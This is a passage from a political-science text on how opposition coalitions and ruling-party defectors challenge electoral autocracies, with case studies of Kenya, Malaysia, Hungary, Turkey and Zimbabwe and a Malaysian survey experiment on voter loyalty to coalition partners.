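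Hungary's government tightened its rules on foreign campaign money after Péter Márki-Zay, the united opposition's candidate for prime minister in 2022, acknowledged that his movement had received money from an American organization. Fidesz nicknamed his allies the "dollar left". A law passed in December 2023 made using foreign money in an election campaign a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and created an office to investigate foreign influence. Tisza still won in 2026, but it had a large base of paying supporters in a fairly rich country. Most parties in Arriola's study had no such base, and many would find it much harder to replace a foreign grant.

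## When ruling-party insiders join the opposition

Politicians who defect from a ruling party can bring the opposition money, votes and experience that it would struggle to find elsewhere. Defections preceded two of the best-known coalition victories, in Kenya in 2002 and Malaysia in 2018, and del Río Rodríguez (2020), in *Should I stay, or should I go?*, considers them crucial to both. But the defectors in both countries also joined a broad alliance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the defections from that of the alliance.

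### Why insiders stay and why they leave

A ruling party gives its politicians offices, contracts and protection from prosecution. A minister who defects loses all of this in return for a share in a government that may never exist. Suppose, for illustration, that the minister's job is worth 50 if the ruler wins and nothing if the ruler loses. Defecting is worth 60 if the opposition wins, but costs the minister 20 in lost business and legal trouble if it doesn't. If p is the opposition's chance of winning, the minister gains by leaving when

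60p − 20(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 54 percent.

Suppose the opposition has a 40 percent chance of winning, and each minister who defects adds five points. A minister who defects alone raises the chance only to 45 percent and is worse off. If three defect together, the chance rises to 55 percent and all three are better off. But none of them can easily find out whether the other two are willing, because anyone they ask may tell the ruler.

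Del Río (2022), in *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies*, treats defection as a coordination problem in which insiders do not know how many colleagues are unhappy or how many voters would follow them. Using the careers of 15,013 ministers and members of parliament in 12 electoral autocracies, del Río found more defections during economic downturns and where the government was losing control of the media. A freer press helps would-be defectors reach discontented voters. Defections were also more common in regimes that relied on many factions and had weak party institutions.

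A fight over the succession can make staying less valuable. A minister who has lost hope of promotion may value staying at only 20, even if the ruler's side wins. This minister would defect if the opposition had at least a 40 percent chance of winning, and so in the example would leave without waiting for anyone else. That departure improves the odds for the next defector. Orhan, writing about former economy minister Ali Babacan's break with Turkey's ruling AKP, describes how one prominent departure makes the next seem less risky, and how recession or scandal can speed up the process.

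Such spirals are uncommon. In *Elite Defection Under Polarization*, Sinanoglu finds that insiders often stay in the ruling party even during a fiscal or political crisis. In data on 25 electoral autocracies from 1993 to 2023, defection was less likely where politics was more polarized. Interviews with Turkish politicians suggest this is because people who change sides fear intimidation and the loss of their friends. Polarization, which can push opposition parties together, may therefore also keep the ruling party together.

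Protests can make it easier for insiders to leave the ruling party. *Under pressure?*, a study of protest campaigns and political splits worldwide from 1970 to 2022, finds that mass protests led to defections when they were peaceful and included several social groups. Such protests offered defectors a "safe landing" among people who might later vote for them.

### Recession and defection

*Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties* (Reuter and Gandhi 2010) tests whether a bad economy splits ruling parties. It covers 227 elections for chief executive between 1946 and 2004, all in dictatorships where a dominant party competed in multiparty elections. The average party in the data fought about four elections.

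Ruling-party insiders were more likely to defect when national income was falling. Whether the country was rich or poor made no clear difference, and neither the party's age nor the size of its majority changed the result much. Reuter and Gandhi argue that a recession gives ambitious insiders an issue to campaign on and a reason to think voters will listen.

A separate analysis found that defections made a ruling party more likely to lose power. This may overstate their effect, because ministers can choose to defect when the ruler is already weak, such as during a recession that would lose the ruler votes even if nobody defected. Studies of coalitions have the same selection problem, since opposition leaders can also choose a good moment to unite.

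The definition of defection also matters. Reuter and Gandhi did not count politicians whom the party had expelled as defectors. This was meant to keep out purges, but it may also exclude rebels who provoked their own expulsion. In parliamentary systems they looked only at the founders and leaders of opposition parties, since nobody could trace every candidate.

A case study of Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the economy from other causes of defection. In 1955 a group of deputies left the governing Democratic Party, which held 93 percent of the seats, and founded the Freedom Party. They left within weeks of riots in Istanbul, during an economic crisis, but they also objected to the government's growing authoritarianism. The new party won 3.7 percent of the vote and four seats in 1957, then merged with the main opposition party.

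However, Reuter and Gandhi note that Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found no link between economic crisis and splits in Mexico's PRI and Taiwan's Kuomintang. Joy Langston, who studied the same two parties, attributes their splits to stronger electoral competition and struggles over the succession, both of which Kenya also had in 2002.

### Kenya: a merger, a successor and a walkout

President Daniel arap Moi's party, KANU, had won the 1997 parliamentary election by only 107 seats to 103. According to the Carter Center's *Observing the 2002 Kenya Elections* (2003), KANU also lost a by-election to Mwai Kibaki's Democratic Party in July 2001, its first such defeat since 1992. Meanwhile, Moi had brought Raila Odinga, who had come third in 1997, into the government as energy minister, and in March 2002 Odinga's National Development Party merged into KANU.

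The merger made Odinga KANU's secretary-general. The party's four vice-chairmanships went to younger politicians, and George Saitoti, the country's vice-president for most of the previous 13 years, got none. Giving posts to former opponents left fewer for loyal members, and research on Russia suggests that this was risky. In *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) followed 4,291 ruling-party candidates and found more defections where the regime shared power with the opposition.

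Moi could not run again and wanted Uhuru Kenyatta, the founding president's son, to succeed him. Kenyatta had lost a parliamentary race in 1997. Nation's *How opposition united to kill the ‘Moi project’* describes how one of Moi's confidants gave up an appointed seat so that Moi could put Kenyatta in parliament and then in the cabinet. Like Kibaki, Kenyatta was a Kikuyu, so Moi could hope that Kenyatta would take some of Kibaki's votes. But Kenyatta had far less experience than the ministers he was being promoted over, several of whom, including Odinga and Saitoti, wanted the presidency themselves.

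Moi made his choice public in July 2002, and the ministers began to campaign openly against it. He dismissed Saitoti at the end of August. The opposition was slow to benefit. Kibaki, Michael Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu had formed an alliance, later called the National Alliance Party of Kenya (NAK). *Election Watch* (2002), a National Democratic Institute (NDI) newsletter, reported in early September that critics faulted the alliance for failing to exploit KANU's disarray. It had not yet named a presidential candidate, and some of its leading members had left. On 26 September, even after NAK had chosen Kibaki, NDI still expected a three-way race between KANU, NAK and a party led by Simeon Nyachae, a former finance minister.

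On 14 October KANU formally nominated Kenyatta. Odinga and other rebels had walked out of the party and taken over a small one, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). At a rally in Nairobi the same day, Odinga told the crowd "Kibaki tosha!", Swahili for "Kibaki is enough". The endorsement surprised some of the other rebels, who had expected to discuss the candidacy first. The opposition had failed to agree on a single candidate in 1992 and 1997. Odinga's endorsement settled the question at once, although Nyachae rejected the choice and ran anyway.

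The LDP and NAK formed the National Rainbow Coalition (NARC) by signing a memorandum on 22 October. They promised to divide the cabinet equally and to create the post of prime minister for Odinga. Wahman regards NARC as chiefly an alliance for winning office, since Kenya's parties differed little over policy. Moi dissolved parliament three days after the signing. According to NDI, this left the coalition little time to organize, and would-be candidates were still changing parties in November.

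Kibaki was badly hurt in a car crash on 3 December and spent part of the campaign in a London hospital. Odinga campaigned for him all over Kenya, according to This Is Africa. On 27 December Kibaki won 62 percent of the vote, Kenyatta 31 and Nyachae 6. Ong reports that NARC won 125 of the 210 elected seats.

### Malaysia: a scandal and an old prime minister

In Malaysia the trigger was a financial scandal. Najib Razak, prime minister since 2009, had set up a state investment fund called 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB). In July 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that almost $700 million had passed into his personal bank accounts. Najib denied wrongdoing, and his supporters said the money was a gift from a Saudi donor. In 2016 the US Justice Department alleged that officials and their associates had stolen more than $3.5 billion from the fund. A new 6 percent sales tax was also making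 Najib unpopular.

Najib replaced the attorney general and sacked his deputy prime minister, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had publicly questioned him about 1MDB. But most of the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the dominant party in the governing National Front, stood by Najib, including the great majority of its local leaders, who depended on the government for posts and contracts.

The most important defector in Malaysia was Mahathir Mohamad, who had been prime minister from 1981 to 2003 and had helped Najib Razak into office. He left the ruling party, UMNO, in February 2016 and founded a new party, Bersatu, with Muhyiddin, whom UMNO had expelled. Muhyiddin was Bersatu's only member of parliament before the 2018 election, so the split brought the opposition far fewer sitting politicians than the walkout in Kenya had.

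Mahathir then had to make peace with Anwar Ibrahim, the deputy he had dismissed in 1998 and then had imprisoned. Anwar was in prison again by 2016, after a second conviction under Najib. That September, the two men met for the first time in 18 years and shook hands in a Kuala Lumpur courtroom, where Anwar was challenging a security law. Bersatu joined the opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan, in 2017.

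In January 2018 the coalition named Mahathir as its candidate for prime minister and Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Ismail, as his deputy. If they won, they would seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would then take over from Mahathir, though the agreement set no date. The parties also divided up the 165 seats of peninsular Malaysia, so every partner received something before the election. Bersatu would contest 52, Anwar's People's Justice Party 51, the mainly Chinese-supported Democratic Action Party (DAP) 35, and Amanah, a moderate Islamic party, 27.

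The Islamist party PAS, which had broken with the rest of the opposition in 2015, ran separately in more than 150 seats. Many analysts expected the three-way contests to save Najib by splitting the opposition vote. However, PAS competed with UMNO for the same conservative Malay voters. If PAS gets s percent in a district, and a share q of its voters would otherwise have chosen the government, its presence improves the coalition's position against the government by

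s(2q − 1)

percentage points, provided that all the others would have chosen the coalition. PAS therefore hurts the government wherever q is above one half, and the coalition wherever it is below.

On 9 May Pakatan Harapan won 113 of the 222 seats, one more than it needed for a majority, and its ally in the state of Sabah won 8. The National Front fell from 133 seats to 79, losing power for the first time since independence in 1957. PAS won 18.

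### What defectors bring, and what they cost

Defectors are most valuable when they bring voters who would not otherwise support the opposition. Odinga brought much of the Luo vote. Mahathir could speak to rural Malays who had always voted for UMNO and feared that the DAP would end their economic privileges. Review of Democracy's *Beating Orbán from the Inside* (2026) argues that Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, reached voters the older opposition could not.

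Defectors may bring money, and they know how the ruling party mobilizes voters and which local officials do its work. Reuter and Szakonyi found that Russian politicians with business connections or a personal following were the most likely to leave the ruling party, because they depended least on the regime. The people an opposition most wants to recruit are therefore also the most likely to join. A defector can also reassure officials that a change of government will not ruin them. Many senior Malaysian civil servants had built their careers under Mahathir, and he frightened them less than a prime minister from the DAP would have, though nobody has measured how much this mattered.

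Some challengers have beaten electoral autocracies without ever having belonged to the ruling party, including Corazon Aquino in the Philippines, Adama Barrow in the Gambia and Bassirou Diomaye Faye in Senegal. Foreign Policy In Focus therefore goes too far in claiming that successful challengers almost never come from the traditional opposition.

Defectors also bring their records in government with them. Saitoti had been Kenya's finance minister during the Goldenberg scandal of the early 1990s, when the treasury paid huge sums for fictitious gold exports, though he denied any wrongdoing. In 1987 Mahathir's government detained more than 100 people without trial, including Lim Kit Siang of the DAP and Mohamad Sabu, who later led Amanah. In 2018 both men's parties had to ask their supporters to vote for Mahathir. A coalition that campaigns against corruption or repression loses some credibility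 when it accepts such defectors, and may lose activists as well.

The defectors' aims are a longer-term risk. Del Río lists several reasons for leaving that are unrelated to democracy, such as becoming a bigger figure in a smaller party or getting illicit income elsewhere. Someone who left because he was passed over may object only to who holds the president's powers, not to the powers themselves. Kenya's rebels had worked comfortably under Moi until he chose Kenyatta as his successor. But an opposition that refused all such people would also have had to reject Kibaki, who was once Moi's vice-president.

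### Did the split or the coalition do the work?

Kenya's 1997 results allow a rough test. Moi won about 40 percent that year, Kibaki 31, Odinga 11, and Wamalwa and Ngilu 8 each. If every leader's voters had followed him or her into a new alliance, the main candidates in 2002 would have received these shares:

| Arrangement in 2002 | KANU (%) | Kibaki (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odinga stays in KANU; Kibaki, Wamalwa and Ngilu unite | 51 | 47 |
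| Odinga leaves, but nobody unites | 40 | 31 |
| Odinga leaves and runs alone; Kibaki, Wamalwa and Ngilu unite | 40 | 47 |
| All four unite | 40 | 58 |

On these figures, Kibaki needed both the opposition alliance and the ruling-party walkout to win. With both, he would have won by 7 points even if Odinga had run alone. Odinga's endorsement raises the lead to 18 points, which would have made the result much harder to falsify.

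The table also complicates Howard and Roessler's view that the opposition in 2002 had much the same votes as before but organized them better. Odinga had taken a sizeable part of those votes into KANU that spring, at least nominally. The opposition could not have pooled them if Moi had kept Odinga loyal.

These are not forecasts. KANU actually fell to 31 percent, because Moi was no longer running and other politicians had left along with Odinga. A separate LDP candidate would probably have taken votes from Kibaki as well. Kalonzo Musyoka, another rebel, was from the same ethnic group as Ngilu and could have competed for her supporters.

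The split and the scandal behind it deserve more of the credit in Malaysia. In 2013 the opposition included PAS and won 51 percent of the vote, but the government won a majority of seats with 47 percent because rural districts had far fewer voters. In 2018 the opposition was less united, but Pakatan Harapan and its Sabah ally won with 48 percent as the government's share dropped to 34 percent.

Mahathir accounts for at most part of the drop. Najib would have lost votes anyway over the sales tax and 1MDB, and many former UMNO voters switched to PAS. Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organization, estimated that only 25 to 30 percent of Malays voted for Pakatan Harapan. Bersatu won just 13 of the 52 seats it contested, though many of them were among the hardest to win. The best evidence for a Mahathir effect is that the coalition won the state governments of Kedah, his home state, and Johor,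 Muhyiddin's home state, while PAS won in Kelantan and Terengganu.

An earlier split in UMNO had failed to remove the party from power. In 1987, after a recession, the former finance minister Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah challenged Mahathir for the leadership and lost by 43 votes. He founded his own party and made separate alliances with PAS and the DAP because the two parties would not work with each other. But by the 1990 election the economy had recovered and was growing by about 9 percent a year. The National Front won 53 percent of the vote and 127 of 180 seats, so a single opposition coalition would probably have lost too.

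In Zimbabwe in 2008, the ruling party split and the economy was in ruins, but the opposition did not unite. Simba Makoni, a former finance minister, broke with President Robert Mugabe that February, when official inflation was above 100,000 percent. Few other senior figures followed him. The opposition Movement for Democratic Change had already divided into two factions, whose talks on an electoral pact had just collapsed. The smaller faction endorsed Makoni for president instead of Morgan Tsvangirai, who led the larger one.

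Makoni officially won 8.3 percent of the vote. Tsvangirai narrowly led Mugabe in the first round and would have won an outright majority with the support of just over a quarter of Makoni's voters. If Makoni had not run and all his supporters had still voted, Mugabe would have needed nearly four-fifths of them to finish ahead of Tsvangirai.

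## How regimes break up coalitions before the vote

A ruler facing an opposition coalition can sometimes stay in power by persuading just one party to leave the coalition. In the bargaining formula used earlier, a smaller party joins if c × k × B exceeds the value of running alone. The ruler can make the coalition less likely to win, which lowers c, or give the partners reason to doubt each other's promises, which lowers k. The ruler can also reward parties that run alone.

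### Offering posts to opponents

In the earlier example, running alone was worth 13 to a party, and joining a coalition with an even chance of victory was worth 20k. Suppose the president often gives ministries to opponents who ran separately. The party thinks a divided opposition has an 80% chance of losing, and that the party would then have a 50% chance of getting a post worth 20. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8 to the value of running alone, raising it to 21. Joining is worth at most 20, even if the party fully trusts its partners, so it stays out.

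A president's offer of posts to opponents who run separately works only if they believe it. In the model in *Democratic Subversion*, a president with only one election to win would never appoint an opponent afterwards. But real presidents usually face another election, and each appointment encourages opponents to run separately next time. The model predicts that only weak presidents will appoint opponents, since every post given to an opponent leaves one fewer for the ruling party.

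Arriola, DeVaro and Meng tested the model on 135 African presidential elections. The gap mentioned earlier, of nearly two candidates, is their estimate after controlling for differences in party systems, wealth and voting rules. Without those controls the gap was almost four, so these differences accounted for about half of it. Weaker presidents did appoint more opponents. Those re-elected with about 60 percent of the vote gave the opposition roughly a quarter of cabinet posts, while those who won nearly 80 percent gave it 15 percent.

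More candidates do not always mean a more divided vote, because many may be minor. Stronger evidence is that, among presidents with below-average vote shares, those who had appointed opponents were more likely to win re-election. Appointing opponents can still help a president under run-off rules. Oppositions won only 7 percent of the elections decided in the first round but 54 percent of the second rounds, so a president has good reason to keep opponents from rallying behind one candidate early on.

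In Cameroon, Paul Biya narrowly beat five opposition candidates in 1992, then brought eight opposition politicians into his cabinet. By 2011 he faced 22 opposition candidates, and the median candidate's vote share had fallen from 4 percent to less than 1 percent.

But a ministry can also finance a future rival. Raila Odinga's party gave about $3,000 a month to Kenyan community fundraisers before he joined President Moi's cabinet in 2001, and more than $5,500 a month afterwards. He quit the cabinet the next year. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade served in Abdou Diouf's cabinet before defeating him. Issa Tchiroma Bakary, one of Biya's ministers, resigned in June 2025 and officially won 35 percent of the vote against him that October.

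### Jailing or barring the candidate

Removing a joint candidate lowers the coalition's chance of winning and reopens the question of who should lead it. The candidate's party will want to name the replacement, while its partners may feel that they promised to support only the original candidate.

The legal grounds for excluding a candidate can be narrow. In July 2025, Cameroon's electoral commission excluded Maurice Kamto, the runner-up in 2018, because another politician had also filed as the candidate of the small party that nominated him. In Turkey, where presidential candidates must have a degree, Istanbul University annulled that of the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025. Police detained him the next day on corruption charges, which he denies. His party, the CHP, still held its presidential primary four days later and let non-members vote. By the party's own count, about 15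 million people took part.

Arrests can also bring an opposition together. Before the 2020 election in Belarus, the authorities jailed one leading challenger, Viktar Babaryka, and refused to register another, Valery Tsapkala. Their campaigns then united behind Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who was running in place of her jailed husband. Neither man could still run, so they gave up little by supporting her.

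### Admitting some opponents and banning others

In a book on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Lust-Okar (2005) examines how a ruler can divide opponents by deciding which of them may take part in legal politics. In what she calls a divided structure of contestation, the regime admits some opposition groups and excludes others. Legal groups may criticize the government, but the regime punishes them severely if they threaten its stability. Lust-Okar argues that protesting alongside a banned group is therefore riskier for them than protesting alone. A banned group faces less risk when it protests with a legal group, because the legal partner gives it some protection.

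Where a regime admits some opponents and bans others, the legal parties often press their demands early in a long economic crisis. As the banned groups grow stronger and more willing to join protests, the legal parties become more cautious and may stop protesting just as public anger peaks. Where the regime admits or excludes all opponents, Lust-Okar expects groups with different aims to work together more as the crisis continues, because cooperation brings no extra punishment.

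Her theory concerns protests and demands for reform, but the same reasoning applies to electoral pacts. If the party in the earlier example expected a punishment of 8 for allying with a banned movement, joining would be worth at most 20 − 8 = 12, less than the 13 it could get alone. Morocco's opposition was divided this way in the late 2000s. The Islamist Justice and Development Party could run in elections, while Justice and Charity, a larger and more radical Islamist movement, had no legal party and operated through social and cultural associations.

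### Court takeovers, decoy parties and early elections

Instead of banning an opposition party, a court can hand it to a more pliable leader. In March 2020 Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled that Nelson Chamisa had taken over the main opposition party improperly, and restored Thokozani Khupe as its acting leader. Khupe had won less than 1 percent of the vote in the 2018 presidential election, compared with Chamisa's 44 percent. Her faction took the party headquarters and removed many of Chamisa's allies from parliament, and its next leader claimed the name of Chamisa's coalition, the MDC Alliance. In January 2022 Chamisa started a new party without the old one's money and buildings. His voters followed him, and the new party won 19 of 28 by-elections two months later.

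In September 2025 a Turkish court suspended the CHP's Istanbul leadership over alleged vote buying at a party congress and appointed a former CHP deputy to run the branch. A ruling like this makes an alliance riskier because other parties cannot be sure who will control their partner by election day.

Decoy parties take votes from real ones or confuse their supporters. In Hungary, a 2013 law gave generous campaign subsidies to parties that ran national lists, and a party then needed candidates in only 27 districts to run one. Eighteen lists appeared on the ballot in 2014 and 23 in 2018. One of the 2014 lists belonged to a Unity Party, although voters already knew the main left-wing alliance as Unity. Prosecutors investigated some of the small parties for forging signatures and misusing public money.

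In Hungary, government opponents accused Fidesz of sponsoring decoy parties, but state campaign subsidies alone could explain why most of them existed. A few hundred votes could decide a close district, and in both 2014 and 2018 Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats, exactly the number it needed to amend the constitution. Parliament later raised the number of districts where a party had to run candidates to qualify for a national list to 71, and only six lists ran in 2022.

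Calling an early election gives parties less time to negotiate. In April 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan brought Turkey's elections forward by more than 16 months, to June. The İYİ Party, a nationalist rival, was only six months old and risked failing to meet the legal conditions for taking part. Fifteen CHP deputies joined it to give it enough members of parliament to qualify. The parties then formed an alliance for the parliamentary election but ran separate presidential candidates. Erdoğan won 52.6 percent in the first round, so the other candidates' combined votes would not have beaten him.

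### How Islamic criminal law split Malaysia's opposition

A wedge issue is one raised to divide the members or voters of an opposing coalition. Turkey's government used the Kurdish question this way in 2023. In Malaysia the issue was hudud, a part of Islamic criminal law whose punishments include amputation and stoning.

Pakatan Rakyat, the opposition alliance formed in 2008, consisted of the Islamist PAS, Anwar Ibrahim's People's Justice Party (PKR) and the DAP, a secular party that opposed hudud. PAS had passed a hudud law in the state of Kelantan in 1993, but the federal constitution kept it from taking effect. In the 2013 election, the alliance won most of the votes, but PAS lost two seats while the DAP gained ten. Some PAS leaders concluded that talking less about an Islamic state had cost them rural Malay voters, and Kelantan's government revived its hudud committee that November.

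*The Politics of Hudud Law Implementation in Malaysia* (Ting 2016) describes how the ruling party, UMNO, responded. In March 2014 the minister for Islamic affairs told parliament that the government would work with any state ready to implement hudud, and suggested that an opposition member introduce a bill. Kelantan announced two bills within a week. Prime Minister Najib Razak said his government had never rejected hudud as divine law, and his deputy proposed a joint committee with PAS to study how to implement it.

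With UMNO's support, PAS had a better chance of passing the law it wanted. The two parties had 109 of the 222 seats in parliament, three short of a majority. This gave PAS a reason to cooperate with UMNO that its own allies could not match, since the DAP would never have voted for the law.

The PAS president, Abdul Hadi Awang, then damaged his partners' trust. The DAP leader Lim Kit Siang writes in *Hadi prepared to destroy Pakatan Rakyat with hudud private member's bill* (2015) that Hadi promised on 8 February to show any bill to the alliance's leadership council first. On 18 March Hadi gave parliament notice of a bill to expand the powers of Islamic courts. The next day Kelantan's assembly passed a revised hudud law, and all 12 UMNO members voted for it. According to Lim, the DAP and PKR first saw Hadi's bill when it appeared on parliament's agenda on 7 April.

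Lim was involved in the quarrel, but Ahmad Awang, a senior PAS politician, made a similar complaint. Ahmad, who was challenging Hadi for the party presidency, blamed the crisis on Hadi's failure to consult the alliance, according to Malay Mail's *PAS presidential nominee* (2015).

The DAP had announced in March that it could no longer work with Hadi, according to RSIS's *DAP-PAS Row Puts PR on Verge of Collapse* (2015). On 6 June the PAS general assembly passed, without debate, a motion to cut ties with the DAP. Ten days later the DAP declared the alliance dead, according to Yusof's *Malaysia's Opposition Bloc Breaks Up* (2015). PKR tried to save it, and a PAS youth leader insisted that his party had not left. The parties had also been quarrelling over PAS's reluctance to let PKR's president, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, stand in by-elections. PAS moderates soon founded their own party, Amanah,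 which the DAP backed, according to RSIS's *Islamist Party is a Key Factor in M'sia Opposition Equation* (2015).

UMNO stood to gain from the hudud debate. Analysts told Malay Mail (2015) that it divided the opposition and distracted voters from an unpopular new sales tax. Ong also sees signs that UMNO had co-opted PAS, including joint appearances, and statements by PAS leaders that UMNO had paid some of their election expenses. Hadi has denied that PAS took UMNO's money.

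But Ting argues that UMNO's support was more than a trick, because federal Islamic officials had wanted harsher sentencing powers for religious courts since at least 2009. The opposition parties could also split without UMNO's help. The DAP had left an earlier alliance with PAS in 2001 over plans for an Islamic state, at a time when Mahathir's government openly opposed hudud. UMNO probably affected the timing of the later split by making hudud look attainable, and Hadi's decision to bypass his partners turned a long-standing disagreement into a split.

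The issue then caused trouble for the government. Parliament did not debate Hadi's bill in 2015. The government gave it priority in 2016 but backed away in 2017. ISEAS (2017), a research institute in Singapore, attributes the retreat to pressure from the ruling coalition's own partners in the Borneo states. Those parties could object before UMNO had committed itself, whereas the DAP learned of Hadi's bill only after he had submitted it.

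### AI-made campaign material in 2025 and 2026

Artificial intelligence has made it easier to fabricate statements by opposition politicians. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister's political director, shared an AI-generated video in which Péter Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint. The video may have been meant to turn older voters away from Magyar's party, Tisza, which had no coalition partners to alienate.

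The V-Dem Institute classifies India as an electoral autocracy. In September 2025, the ruling party's branch in Assam posted an AI-generated video that showed Muslims taking over the state if the party lost. The video exploited religious divisions among voters whom the opposition Congress party needed to unite.

Nobody appears to have measured whether either video changed votes. A fake recording of one leader insulting or plotting against another would attack a coalition more directly, because it would lower trust between the partners even if few voters heard it. Well-documented examples from these two years are hard to find, perhaps partly because such a recording could circulate privately.

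### What has kept coalitions together

A coalition whose candidate is barred can prevent a long fight over the succession by quickly naming a substitute, as Senegal's opposition did when the courts excluded Ousmane Sonko. One substitute may not be enough. In 2024, Venezuela's authorities blocked both María Corina Machado and her first replacement. A coalition is safer if its partners agree beforehand on the order of succession and on whether the original power-sharing deal would still apply under a substitute.

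Malaysia's opposition left its most divisive questions out of its 1999 manifesto, as Yemen's alliance of Islamists and socialists did in 2005. According to Ong, the manifesto mentioned neither PAS's goal of an Islamic state nor the DAP's call for equal treatment of all ethnic groups. Coalition partners can avoid such questions only until one of them has both the power and a reason to act. PAS controlled Kelantan's assembly, so it could pass a law there without its allies. The Pakatan Rakyat coalition required consensus on major decisions, but the only penalty for ignoring this rule was breaking up the coalition.

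Wedge issues are less effective when a party has prepared its own members to accept its coalition partners. Ong classified 196 articles about the opposition in the DAP's newsletter. About two-thirds of those from 2001 to 2004, after the earlier alliance had collapsed, criticized the other opposition parties or explained why the DAP could not work with them. From 2010 to 2013, more than 80 percent portrayed the DAP's partners favourably. The alliance still broke up in 2015, mainly because of trouble from PAS.

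If partners answer the government's offers together, none has to fear that another is making a private deal. In February 2009, Yemen's alliance negotiated as a bloc and agreed to postpone the parliamentary election for two years in return for talks on reform. The alliance survived, but most of the promised reforms never came. The CHP protected a coalition in another way, by lending deputies to the İYİ Party, which gave a partner something valuable before the vote.

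*Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, which covers 20 African non-democracies from 1990 to 2014, finds that well-organized parties were more likely to resist co-optation. Leaders who depend on activists risk losing their positions if they accept a government post. Activists also undermine co-optation in divided parties by encouraging opportunistic fights over the leadership.

The WFD brief adds that a visible organization is easier for a regime to target. Chamisa tried to avoid this by giving his new party in Zimbabwe almost no formal structure. After the 2023 election, a little-known politician claimed to be the party's secretary-general and told parliament to remove several of the party's members. The speaker complied. The party had no published list of officers, so it struggled to prove that the man did not hold the post.

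## Whether each party's supporters follow the coalition

Party leaders can agree on a joint candidate, but their supporters still have to vote for that candidate. In 2018, Malaysia's opposition parties divided up the peninsula's districts, so many supporters of Mahathir's party, Bersatu, could vote for the coalition only by choosing a candidate from another party. In some districts that party was the DAP, the partner with which Bersatu had least in common.

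Voters may refuse to follow their party into a coalition because they dislike the partner more than the ruler, or doubt that parties with so little in common can govern together. Public employees may fear losing their jobs if they support it. People who think officials will invent the result have little reason to take risks for any party, especially one they dislike.

### Which supporters are most likely to leave

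Gandhi and Ong (2019), in *Committed or Conditional Democrats*, imagine three parties on a line. The ruling party, I, is at one end, opposition party A is fairly close to it, and opposition party D is at the far end. A and D ally and run one candidate between them in each district. If the alliance wins, the partner with more districts gets the premiership and sets policy, while the other gets some ministries. Voters care about replacing the ruler, about policy and about posts for their own party.

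In this model, a supporter of A who has to choose between D and the ruling party votes for D if

T + P > |A − D| − |A − I|

T is the value the voter puts on replacing the ruler, and P is the value of the posts A would get. The right-hand side is the distance from the voter's policies to D's, minus the distance from the voter's policies to the ruling party's. Suppose the ruling party, I, is at 0, A is at 2 and D is at 10. A's supporters will vote for D only if T + P is greater than 8 − 2 = 6. For D's supporters, who may have to vote for A, the right-hand side is 8 − 10 = −2, so they prefer A to the ruling party even if they care nothing about posts or a change of government.

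The same model can include fear and fatalism. Let h be the chance that the ruler respects an opposition victory, and r the expected punishment for voting against the government. If T + P = 9, a supporter of A gains 9 − 6 = 3 from a government led by D, and 9 + 2 = 11 from one led by A. With r = 1, that supporter will vote for D only if h is above one third, but for A if h is above one eleventh. A rumour of fraud may therefore greatly reduce the votes a party's supporters give to its partners' candidates, while hardly affecting the votes they give to its own.

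To keep such voters, parties can campaign under a shared name, logo and manifesto and endorse each other's candidates, as Ong describes.

### Testing Malaysian voters

Gandhi and Ong tested their theory in 2017, before Pakatan Harapan had named its candidate for prime minister. Bersatu defended economic privileges for Malays, and its supporters could switch to UMNO or PAS. The DAP wanted equal treatment for all ethnic groups. Its mostly Chinese and Indian supporters had fewer alternatives, because they had largely lost faith in the Chinese and Indian parties allied with UMNO.

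In August and September, interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,277 people in peninsular Malaysia who supported one of the coalition's four parties. The interviewers told all of them that the government would certainly win if the four parties ran separately, then asked how likely they were to vote for a coalition candidate. More than 90 percent said they intended to.

After some other questions, the interviewers divided people at random into three groups. The first heard only that the coalition might win if it stayed together. The second also heard that surveys showed the DAP winning the most seats in the coalition, so the DAP's leader would become prime minister. The third heard the same about Bersatu instead. The interviewers then asked everyone again how likely they were to vote for the coalition.

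Among Bersatu's supporters, the prospect of a DAP prime minister reduced support for the coalition by 32 percentage points compared with the first group. In Gandhi and Ong's main statistical model, the drop was 30 points larger than among supporters of the other three parties. DAP supporters who heard that Bersatu would lead did not turn away from the coalition.

Amanah was also small and new, but its supporters barely reacted to the idea of a DAP prime minister. This suggests that supporters of small new parties don't resent every large partner regardless of its policies. Amanah's leaders had been close to the DAP for years. The interviewers also questioned 918 PAS supporters. About 55 percent were at first willing to vote for the coalition, even though PAS was not in it. The message about the DAP reduced PAS supporters' willingness by about 14 points more than it reduced that of other opposition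 supporters.

Ethnic prejudice is harder to rule out. More than two-thirds of Bersatu and PAS supporters explained criticism of the DAP by saying that it did not represent majority interests. Gandhi and Ong take this as an objection to the party's policies, but Malays are the majority in Malaysia, so it could just as well be an objection to Chinese politicians. Fewer than 6 percent of the people contacted took part, and changing an answer on the telephone is easier than changing a vote, so the experiment is better evidence of who was likely to leave than of how many would have left.

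In January 2018 the coalition chose Mahathir, which removed the doubt about who would lead. Gandhi and Ong consider this choice critical to its victory. They calculate that if 30 percent of Bersatu's supporters had deserted, the coalition would have lost between 5 and 12 of the 40 seats it took from the government, and so lost its one-seat majority. But the coalition and its ally in Sabah together had nine seats to spare, so they would have kept their joint majority unless the coalition lost ten or more.

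### Chile's yes-or-no question

Chile's opposition faced a simpler choice in the plebiscite of 5 October 1988. General Augusto Pinochet had ruled since overthrowing the socialist president Salvador Allende in 1973. The country had no elected parliament, so it was not an electoral authoritarian regime in the strict sense. But the 1980 constitution, which Pinochet's allies wrote, required a vote on a single candidate named by the junta, made up of the heads of the armed forces and the national police. In August 1988 the junta named Pinochet. If most people voted Yes, he would govern for another eight years; if they voted No, Chile would hold an open presidential election the following year.

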